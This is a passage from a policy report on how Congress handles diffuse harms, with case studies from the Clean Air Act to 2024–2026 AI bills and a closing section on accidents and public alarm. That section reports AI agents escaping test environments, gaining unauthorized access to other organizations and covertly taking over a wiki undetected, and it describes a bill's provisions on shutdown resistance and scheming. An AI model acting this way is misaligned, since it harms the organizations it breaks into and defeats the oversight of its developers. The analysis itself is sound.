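Some scholars give less credit to the rivalry. Christopher Ahlers sees the act as the next step in a gradual evolution, rather than a response to the events of 1970, as the traditional view holds. The earlier laws helped by funding research and giving Muskie years of practice, but their small steps don't explain the sudden jump to a 90% cut. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) argues that older industrial states, which were already moving toward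 regulation, gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. The unanimous Senate vote is hard to reconcile with this argument, because senators from the states that stood to lose could have opposed the act.

Carmakers also had one reason to want a federal law. California had begun setting its own rules in the early 1960s, and by 1965 the industry preferred one national standard to fifty different ones. In 1967 Congress compromised by overriding other states' standards for new cars but letting California keep stricter ones. Carmakers' support did not extend to the 90% cut. Nixon considered a veto because of it, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), but aides persuaded him to sign on December 31 and seek changes later. Carmakers did win delays, but the act is still the basis of federal air pollution law.

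### Climate change

The historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues show that Muskie and his Republican counterpart, Howard Baker, had heard about greenhouse gases before they wrote the 1970 act. The public heard much later. On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute, told the Senate energy committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He added that scientists could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence" (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988).

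Senate staff had scheduled the hearing for a time of year when Washington would be hot. The temperature reached 101 degrees Fahrenheit, and 15 television cameras were in the room, according to Grist's *A Climate Hero*. Farmers were losing their crops to a severe drought, and they could have been the identifiable victims that a diffuse harm usually lacks. But the Associated Press reported Hansen as saying that nobody could blame the current drought on the greenhouse effect, although future warming would make such droughts much more common. This was good science, but it meant that no individual farmer could say carbon dioxide had caused his losses.

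Within weeks, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*. None became law. As with nanotechnology, a study was an easier first step, and in 1990 Congress passed a research act that requires regular national assessments of climate change.

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) that after Republicans won both chambers in 1994, scientists who doubted the mainstream view on climate change began to appear at hearings about as often as leading scientists who held it. At a House Science Committee hearing in March 2017, the climate scientist Michael Mann said he was the only one of the four witnesses who held the mainstream view. One of the other three, Roger Pielke Jr., accepted that people were warming the planet but disputed claims about disaster losses, so the label "skeptic"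 covers several positions.

By the usual estimate, about 97% of climate scientists think people are causing global warming. A random panel of four climate scientists would split evenly about once in 200 tries. Panels at hearings split evenly because each party invites witnesses and the parties disagree. Viewers can easily mistake this for a disagreement among scientists.

Unanimity did not necessarily make action more likely. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Members of both parties had agreed on conditions that the treaty under negotiation was unlikely to meet.

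The best chance for a limit on emissions came in 2009. Both 2008 presidential nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, had supported a "cap-and-trade" system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues allowances that companies can buy and sell. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill that would cut emissions from their 2005 level by 17% by 2020 and by 83% by 2050. Its sponsors had won over power companies and other industries by offering about 85% of the early allowances for free. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the average household's net cost in 2020 at about $175.

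The bill never reached a vote in the Senate, where supporters needed 60 votes. Lindsey Graham, the Republican working on a compromise with two colleagues, pulled out in April 2010, and Majority Leader Harry Reid gave up in July. McCain had stopped supporting cap-and-trade, Republicans were now gaining votes by calling it a tax, and unemployment was near 10%. Johnston attributes the failure of climate legislation to geography, because most states would have lost more than they gained in the short and medium term. A senator from a coal state could vote against the bill on those grounds without disputing the science.

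The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 instead offered about $370 billion over ten years for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for companies that make or use clean power and for people who buy electric cars. Taxpayers shared the cost, although the law also raised taxes on large corporations. In Wilson's terms, sponsors had moved from a policy that hurt organized groups toward one that benefited such groups.

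Senate procedure also favored tax credits. Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain bills by a simple majority but excludes provisions that don't affect spending or revenue, so a tax credit qualifies more easily than an emissions limit. No Republican voted for the bill, and the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

Companies that receive subsidies will lobby to keep them. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. The following July, Congress still ended the credits for electric cars and set an early phase-out for most of those for wind and solar power. Republicans did this through reconciliation, as the Democrats had. A law that passes without the other party's votes is easier for that party to undo.

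### Online privacy and social media

When companies collect data, the harm to any one person is usually small and hard to notice. The House Energy and Commerce Committee alone held 13 hearings on data privacy in 2023 and 2024, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank.

The choice of witnesses affected how members understood the problem. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in September 2018, the witnesses came from AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter. According to EFF (2018), a digital rights group, all of them supported a federal law that would override California's new privacy act. The law professor Ari Waldman reviewed more than fifteen of the committee's hearings from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that industry executives had presented privacy as a matter of control "every time" (quoted in Leach).

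On this view, privacy means that each person decides what to disclose, when and to whom. So a company that shows a notice and gets a click has respected its user's privacy, however much data it then collects. Because the user has technically agreed, she can't easily come forward as a victim. The remedy is another consent button, which costs companies far less than a limit on what they may collect.

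The committee took a similar view to the executives, describing the purpose of a December 2019 hearing as giving consumers more "security, transparency, choice, and control", according to McDermott+'s *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Privacy Data* (2019). After complaints about industry-heavy panels, its chairman promised to invite consumer groups, EFF reported. The witnesses at a May 2019 hearing were Ireland's data protection commissioner, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the heads of two nonprofits, according to WilmerHale's *Senate Holds Hearing on Consumer Perspectives* (2019). Waldman's finding is strong evidence of what companies wanted senators to believe, but weaker evidence that senators believed it because of the companies.

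His article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* gives a broader explanation. Members of Congress had introduced eleven comprehensive privacy bills in four years, and most combined individual rights with compliance work inside companies. Waldman argues that years of consent buttons and privacy officers had made this approach seem normal to regulators, companies and users alike. If he is right, members of the two parties reached a consensus on the general model without ever negotiating it. They still couldn't pass a bill, because they disagreed about other things:

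- **2019:** A bipartisan group of senators had been meeting since late 2018 and hoped to have a bill by late May, according to Project DISCO's *Senate Commerce Committee Hears Consumer Perspectives on Privacy Legislation*. By the end of the year, the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat had produced separate proposals.
- **2022:** The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill, but it never got a floor vote (AdExchanger's *A Core Concept Of Ad Industry Self-Regulation Is Under Siege*). Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected to overriding her state's law.
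- **2024:** A Democratic senator and a Republican representative, both committee chairs, tried again. Their bill collapsed after negotiators removed key civil rights provisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Protecting Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*.
- **2026:** Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April. At its hearing in June, the two parties disagreed sharply over whether to replace stronger state laws.

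The 2024 collapse shows that cutting contested parts from a text to win agreement can also lose support. The cuts that made the bill acceptable to some Republicans led civil rights groups and many Democrats to withdraw their support.

The June 2026 panel included one consumer advocate, a software trade group, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce and a former Texas official who had enforced that state's privacy law. Consent was still in dispute, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). By then, 22 states had their own privacy laws (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026).

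Congress had still passed no general privacy law by late September 2026. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who called the chance of one by the end of the year "vanishingly small". One reason he gave was that few legislative days remained and other subjects, including catastrophic AI risk, were competing for them. This is slight evidence for the distraction argument, though privacy bills had been failing for years before Congress took much interest in AI catastrophes.

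Congress did act on privacy when someone described a narrower problem. In April 2024 it banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries such as China. Its main online privacy law, passed in 1998 about three months after its introduction, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. That law also relies on consent, but from parents, who are likely to complain to a member of Congress if something goes wrong.

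Parents were also at the center of the debate over social media. In January 2024 they held up photographs of children they had lost while the heads of five companies testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stood and apologized to them. That July the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill requiring platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. House leaders worried about its effect on free speech, and the House never voted on it in that Congress. The Take It Down Act, which young victims also supported, covered a much narrower harm and became law in 2025.

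Alongside these stories, lawmakers still talked about users' choice. At a July 2025 hearing, Senate subcommittee chair Marsha Blackburn said that "our children are the product" online and that users should be in control, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Hearing on Safeguarding Americans' Online Data*.

### What made the difference?

Victims who can trace their injury, a rival politician's bid and a remedy that pays someone could each turn a spread-out harm into a law:

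| Measure | Traceable victims? | Rival politicians bidding? | Remedy pays someone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Few | Yes | Only a little | Enacted, nearly unanimously |
| Cap-and-trade, 2009–2010 | Few | In 2008, but not by 2010 | Partly, through free allowances | Passed the House only |
| Climate subsidies, 2022 | Few | No | Yes | Enacted by one party, then cut back |
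| General privacy law | Few | No | Partly, by sparing companies stricter state rules | Not enacted |
| Social media safety for minors, 2024 | Yes | No, the parties cooperated | No | Passed the Senate only |

Traceable victims draw Congress's attention to a subject and make a bill on it hard to vote against. But the Clean Air Act passed with few of them, and the children's safety bill stalled despite having them. Such victims seem to help most when the remedy is also narrow. Their stories can limit the problem Congress addresses, since a law about children's accounts doesn't cover everyone else's data.

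Competition between political rivals produced the strictest of the five laws. *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (2019), a textbook chapter, explains that presidential politics suits diffuse harms because a candidate needs a national constituency and looks for broad, visible benefits. But such competition is fragile. In 2008 the two nominees agreed on cap-and-trade, but the agreement didn't last until the vote. Competition seems to need a public that rewards stronger proposals, and in 1970 almost nobody rewarded weaker ones.

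Paying people or companies is the most dependable way to reduce their opposition, but it wasn't enough for cap-and-trade, which gave allowances to many of the companies whose costs it could have raised. Payment can also leave the harm in place, since a company can claim a credit for building a solar farm and keep running its coal plant.

### AI's effects on jobs, electricity prices and information

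Of the three harms, Congress is most likely to act on rising electricity prices. People see them on a bill every month, and the increases are largest in particular regions. Politicians already compete to offer relief. Mikie Sherrill, who won the 2025 election for governor of New Jersey, promised during the campaign to freeze utility rates. The House task force's proposal on who should pay for new power lines and plants would protect households at the expense of a few rich companies, much as the 1970 act did. But state regulators set most retail prices, so this competition may take place among governors and never reach Congress.

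Job loss is a more mixed case. Laid-off workers can testify, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether software is the reason. Presidential candidates already compete over unemployment, so a contest like the one between Nixon and Muskie is easy to imagine. Retraining money goes to colleges, unions and employers, which helps explain why the four senators and the House task force were both comfortable recommending retraining. But it does much less for people who would have filled jobs that are never created.

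Almost nothing pushes Congress to protect the reliability of information, since hardly anyone can trace the harm. Politicians are unlikely to compete to fix the problem, because each side accuses the other of lying and a general rule against falsehood would conflict with the First Amendment. The companies that sell detection software are a small lobby. Congress is more likely to protect children and candidates who appear in fakes, but the wider loss of trust would continue.

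## What happens to an AI risk after a bipartisan group endorses it?

The four senators behind the roadmap asked committees to turn it into law, but they couldn't make the committee chairs act. The Future of Life Institute worried that leaving so much to committees might delay legislation until it was too late to help. The Senate Commerce Committee moved fairly quickly, though. It approved ten AI bills on July 31, 2024, eleven weeks after the roadmap came out, but the bills then ran into trouble.

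### Ten bills and one winter

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists the ten bills and their votes. Nine passed by voice vote, and the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing power and data, passed 19 to 7. Eight of the ten dealt with research, training, public awareness, or standards and testing methods. The best known of these was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law.

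Only two of the ten mainly set obligations for companies or individuals. One came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, who wanted "some basic rules of the road" for the highest-impact uses of AI, according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). The other was the Take It Down Act on intimate images.

The bill on the AI Safety Institute also changed in committee. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that the committee adopted several amendments from Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican. One would have required the president to stop federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The roadmap had recommended that committees fill gaps in the law on discrimination. The amended bill, co-sponsored by Todd Young, one of the roadmap's four authors, would have blocked some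 of the ways to do that.

The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), considered the bills unlikely to pass because little time remained in an election year, and guessed that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, would try to attach them to must-pass legislation. Schumer later said that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to get AI legislation done by the end of the year. Republicans won the Senate in November. Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left and saw little reason for Republicans to make deals when they would soon be in charge. According to Schumer, Senate Republicans walked away.

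Cruz and a few other Republicans had also kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills, Axios (2024) reported. He saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee, no other senator had supported his proposal to replace the AI Safety Institute bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar. But a holdout has more power at the end of a session than in a committee vote, because leaders have no time to get around him.

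The annual defense act passed on December 18. Its AI provisions directed defense agencies to start pilot programs but did not substantially regulate the use of AI, according to *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024). On the same day, the Commerce Committee formally reported Thune's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which it had approved nearly five months earlier.

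The AI Safety Institute bill had support from Democrats, Republicans and industry, including Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a letter backing it. Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the House version, said he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would advance, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, was less impressed because the bill included no money. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said. The institute was then running on a $10 million grant.

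None of the ten bills became law that winter. Young offered to rename the institute if that would help. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without a statute, dropping "safety" from the name.

### Catastrophic risk: two bills, neither put to a vote

In April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, four other senators sent a framework on extreme risks to the group writing it. The four were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Reed's office, described it as the first congressional framework to deal only with such risks. The framework proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to stop people from using them for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks.

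The framework didn't cover loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Malo Bourgon represented at the doomsday forum, pointed this out in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It warned that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when the people using it meant well.

The senators introduced a bill on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The title had been about mitigating risks, but it was now the "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act". According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office, a new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release. The bill included "a presumption of approval", so the new office would have needed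 a reason to block a release. The bill still dealt with misuse, though the new office would also have studied future risks and reported on them to Congress.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was a licensing proposal with sponsors from both parties. It had about two weeks to pass before the Congress ended in early January, when Romney also retired. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct.

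On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that addresses loss of control, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system resisting shutdown or pursuing goals its designers didn't intend. The bill also covers "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

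Despite the penalty, the duty is narrow, because a developer has to take part in the tests but the bill doesn't say that its system has to pass them. The Secretary of Energy would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. Testing before writing permanent rules is sensible for a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure, and it answers the objection that campaigners against loss of control have no remedy to offer. But the bill defines loss of control loosely, since a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators could be a rogue superintelligence or a badly configured chatbot.

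Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was firmer than the roadmap and addressed a more contested risk, as would be expected with two sponsors instead of four. However, the two senators chose each other because they already agreed, so the number of sponsors isn't the only difference. The Senate sent their bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. In September 2026 they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

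### Intimate images: the same agreement, twice

Cruz also sponsored the Take It Down Act, the only one of the ten Commerce bills to become law the following spring. Chow (2025) traced the bill's history in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*. In October 2023 two girls, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, learned that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. Berry's mother contacted Cruz's office, which drafted a bill, and both girls testified at a hearing he organized in Texas.

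The bill then passed the Senate unanimously, but the House didn't vote on it in 2024. Negotiators put it into a year-end spending package that contained no other bill to regulate AI, according to Axios (2024), but that deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged members to reject it.

In February 2025 the Senate again passed the bill unanimously, and this time the House passed it too, in April. Senators had already agreed about the harm the first time, but the people in charge had since changed. Cruz had become chair in January, and his staff had persuaded Snapchat and Meta to support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group, said companies could accept it partly because it didn't change Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March. A Cruz spokesperson told Chow that the hardest part of passing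 such bills is getting floor time, and that her support secured it.

The DEFIANCE Act helps separate the victims' influence from the sponsor's. Democrats Dick Durbin and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led the bill, which would have let victims of the same kind of forged images sue. It too passed the Senate without objection in 2024, but it got no House vote. Chow reported that it had seemed the more likely of the two to pass while Biden was president. When Republicans took over, the bill the Republican chair backed went first. Sympathetic victims can apparently get both bills through the Senate, but which one becomes law depends on who controls the schedule.

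### Jobs: a bill to count the losses

The clearest case involving a harm spread over many workers is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced on November 5, 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. "Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to its health, education and labor committee, and AIP's legislative tracker, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, lists no action since then.

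*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, found six bills on the subject from March 2025 to March 2026. They mostly proposed collecting data and supporting training, which is about as far as the roadmap and the House task force went. GovAI questioned whether anyone can reliably say which layoffs AI caused. An executive might blame AI for cuts she would have made anyway, or not mention AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

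Another of the six, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that it got a subcommittee hearing in July 2026. It would require less of companies than Hawley and Warner's bill, so Wilson's account would explain why it got further. But Banks chairs the subcommittee, which alone could explain the hearing.

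### Ninety-nine votes against a ban

The widest agreement on AI in this period was on blocking a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the House passed in spring 2025 as part of a budget reconciliation bill. Senate Republicans tied the halt to federal broadband money. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* put that money at $500 million, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording held $42 billion hostage.

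The AI moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's side listed opponents including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

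Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes it as a five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws such as those on child safety and deepfakes. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting for it.

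Senators could vote to delete the ban for different reasons, without agreeing about AI. The Markup (2025) reported that some Republicans worried about deepfakes, jobs or states' rights, and others about losing broadband grants. To write a federal rule, they would have had to settle which of these concerns mattered and who should pay. The vote only deleted a paragraph, so it created no new protection against any risk. It also makes the opposition look more united than it was, because Cruz had wanted the ban and gave up only after his compromise collapsed.

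Voting procedure also mattered, as Arnold's idea of traceability would predict. House members had voted on the ban as part of a huge budget bill, while senators had to vote on it by itself, with their governors watching.

The White House tried again that autumn to ban state AI regulation through the defense bill and failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years as part of a broader federal framework, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Republicans still disagreed with one another over an AI package that July (Duball, 2026).

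### Lobbyists and campaign money

Lobbying, as well as consensus-building, could keep a risk out of law. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, according to Sludge (2026). They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, or almost seven for every member of Congress, and their number had grown 168% since 2022. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once, and some of them wanted stricter rules. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

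Companies' losses suggest that lobbying doesn't decide everything, though. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the AI Safety Institute bill, and it died. Microsoft and Meta wanted the ban on state laws more than anything else, and it lost by 98 votes. Companies may be better at stopping bills than at passing them, since a single gatekeeper can stop a bill, but the record contains little direct evidence of this.

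Election spending came later. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. Nearly all of that came from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. By April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Citation Needed, which tracks campaign filings, found $80.8 million. One affiliate doesn't have to name its donors, which may explain some of the gap.

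On the other side, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Candidates who favored such rules did reasonably well in June 2026 primaries, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) called them "far from silenced". Neither side's election money can explain why the 2024 bills failed, because these groups hadn't yet begun spending it, but it could still affect how members vote on newer bills or whether they sponsor them.

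### The White House

Trump influenced AI legislation most when a bill needed a place on Congress's schedule. He helped kill the 2024 spending deal, and Melania Trump's advocacy moved the Take It Down Act forward. His campaign had also promised to repeal the order under which Biden created the AI Safety Institute, which gave Republicans a reason not to make the institute permanent.

But White House opposition can't explain every failure, because the 2024 bills stalled under Biden, who was friendly to AI regulation. White House support doesn't guarantee success either, as the 99–1 vote showed. Trump himself didn't speak publicly for the ban before that vote, so it tested his advisers' influence more than his own. Since 2025, sponsors of strict AI rules have also had to consider a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override.

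### How a new issue becomes partisan

The state study by Jacobson and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how party division develops. The researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Of the 129 who answered, 65% were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Most respondents in both parties agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI without waiting, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about means, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Only about 43 Democrats answered, so each answer accounted for more than two percentage points of the Democratic figures. In a sample this small, finding no significant difference between the parties is weak evidence that they agreed.

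Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws passed, using hearings, testimony and votes. They identified four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan:

| Trigger | Where agreement held | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Secret software in decisions on release before trial (Idaho, 2019) | Racial bias in insurance pricing (Colorado, 2021) |
| The policy tool | Telling job applicants that AI will assess their videos (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
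| Who takes part | Six academics backing limits on facial recognition (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| The policy area it joins | Government use of technology (Idaho, 2019) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) |

Bipartisan agreement broke down more completely over the Colorado insurance law, which passed on a party-line vote, than over the Illinois amendment, which only a small group of Republicans opposed.

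Idaho's bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents called the bias speculative or denied it existed. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept public access to the documents, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped to write the bill. This is a rare case in which the record shows when and why a risk was dropped from a bill to win support. But Republicans dominated the legislature, so the sponsor was mainly winning over his own party.

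Jacobson and colleagues suggest that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans accept it because it imposes little burden and implies that using AI is fine. If so, the parties support the same rule for opposing reasons, and their disagreement will surface when someone proposes the next step. The AI Safety Institute bill fits this pattern. Young and Rounds valued it as a source of standards, while Cruz saw it as the start of Biden-style regulation. His amendment targeted fairness, which also divided legislators in Colorado and Illinois.

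The four cases come from only five regulatory AI laws that states enacted from 2019 to 2022, so the study leaves out any bill that partisanship or lobbying killed early.

### Telling the causes apart

The effect of seeking bipartisan agreement is hard to separate from the effect of party division, because Congress needs such agreement mainly when the parties are divided. States where one party can pass laws alone offer a partial test. If the need for signatures from both parties removes contested risks, these states should keep more of them, even with similar lobbying. California did include loss of control in a law, SB 53. But Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed the stronger SB 1047, even though it did not need Republican support.

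Dated drafts would be better evidence. If negotiators remove a risk to win a signature, it should disappear between one private draft and the next, as the bias requirement did in public in Idaho. If lobbyists remove it, the change should follow a company's request, and the new wording may resemble what the company proposed. Lobbying disclosures usually name the bill but not the change the client wanted, so researchers would need letters, emails or interviews with staff. The Romney group's framework already omitted loss of control when it was first published, so only earlier drafts could show whether anyone had proposed including it.

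White House opposition should make bills do worse after January 2025 than similar bills did before. The sample is small, though, and none of the ten Commerce bills passed under Biden, so there is little room for a decline.

The ten AI bills can also be compared with the 22 bills on other subjects, including lithium batteries and sea turtles, that the Commerce Committee approved at the same meeting in July 2024. If the other bills became law at about the same rate, the AI bills probably died from the usual shortage of floor time. If the other bills did much better, something about AI, such as its lobbyists or its growing partisanship, held the AI bills back. The comparison wouldn't cover risks that senators dropped before they had a bill to approve.

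## Do accidents and public alarm change which AI risks Congress takes up?

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on loss of control had sat in committee for about ten months when, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress could now point to an actual incident. Their response over the next five months gives some idea of whether an accident can get Congress to act on a risk when hearings and forums have not.

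### What an accident is supposed to do

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so organized interests have no head start in describing it.

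In Birkland's account, people who want change treat a disaster as proof that the rules need to change, while people who are content with the existing rules call it an isolated accident. A disaster should therefore matter most where an organized group already has a proposal. Scientists and engineers pressed for safety measures after each earthquake, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

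The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the textbook example of an accident that led Congress to act. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The accident at Three Mile Island had a less clear effect because both sides of the nuclear power debate were already organized. Critics pointed to the melted reactor core, and defenders replied that the containment building had held.

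If the theory applies to AI, attention in 2026 should have risen mainly for the kind of harm people had just seen. Members who already had bills should have benefited first, and opponents of regulation should have tried to downplay the event.

### From the breach to the resignations

The July breach meets most of Birkland's conditions, since it was sudden and unprecedented and suggested that worse was possible. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), Anthropic then warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. On October 9 the company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies.

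But the direct victims were organizations, so no injured person could testify. A related incident fits the theory badly because it was a slow failure that somebody had to discover, not a sudden, visible accident. OpenAI's models took over a German wiki for two months, and no monitoring system detected it. Two outside researchers found the takeover by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

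Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Other current and former employees of the two companies also raised the alarm publicly.

A resignation isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it harms nobody. Yet on September 15, two months after the breach, Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week since those warnings. This timing doesn't prove that the warnings mattered more than the breach. Congress is usually away for most of August, and Suhas Subramanyam was already trying that month to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act. The breach may also have made the warnings easier to believe.

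In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Legislators can learn little from the 91%, because almost anyone can favor "guardrails" before hearing what they are and who pays for them. A more useful figure, which House members cited in November, is that 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI.

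### What Congress did with the alarm

Senate Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the alarm, according to several senators. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quoted Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies "can self-police". President Trump had called the danger a "hoax" the day before. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with that word but wanted industry to take the lead.

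In Birkland's account, the people who play down an accident are usually the ones whose business it threatens. In this case, the Speaker and the president played down the breach. OpenAI, whose agent had caused it, was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, but ones based on requirements it said it already met. Proposing such rules can also limit the consequences of an accident, because a company that writes the remedy can keep its own compliance costs low.

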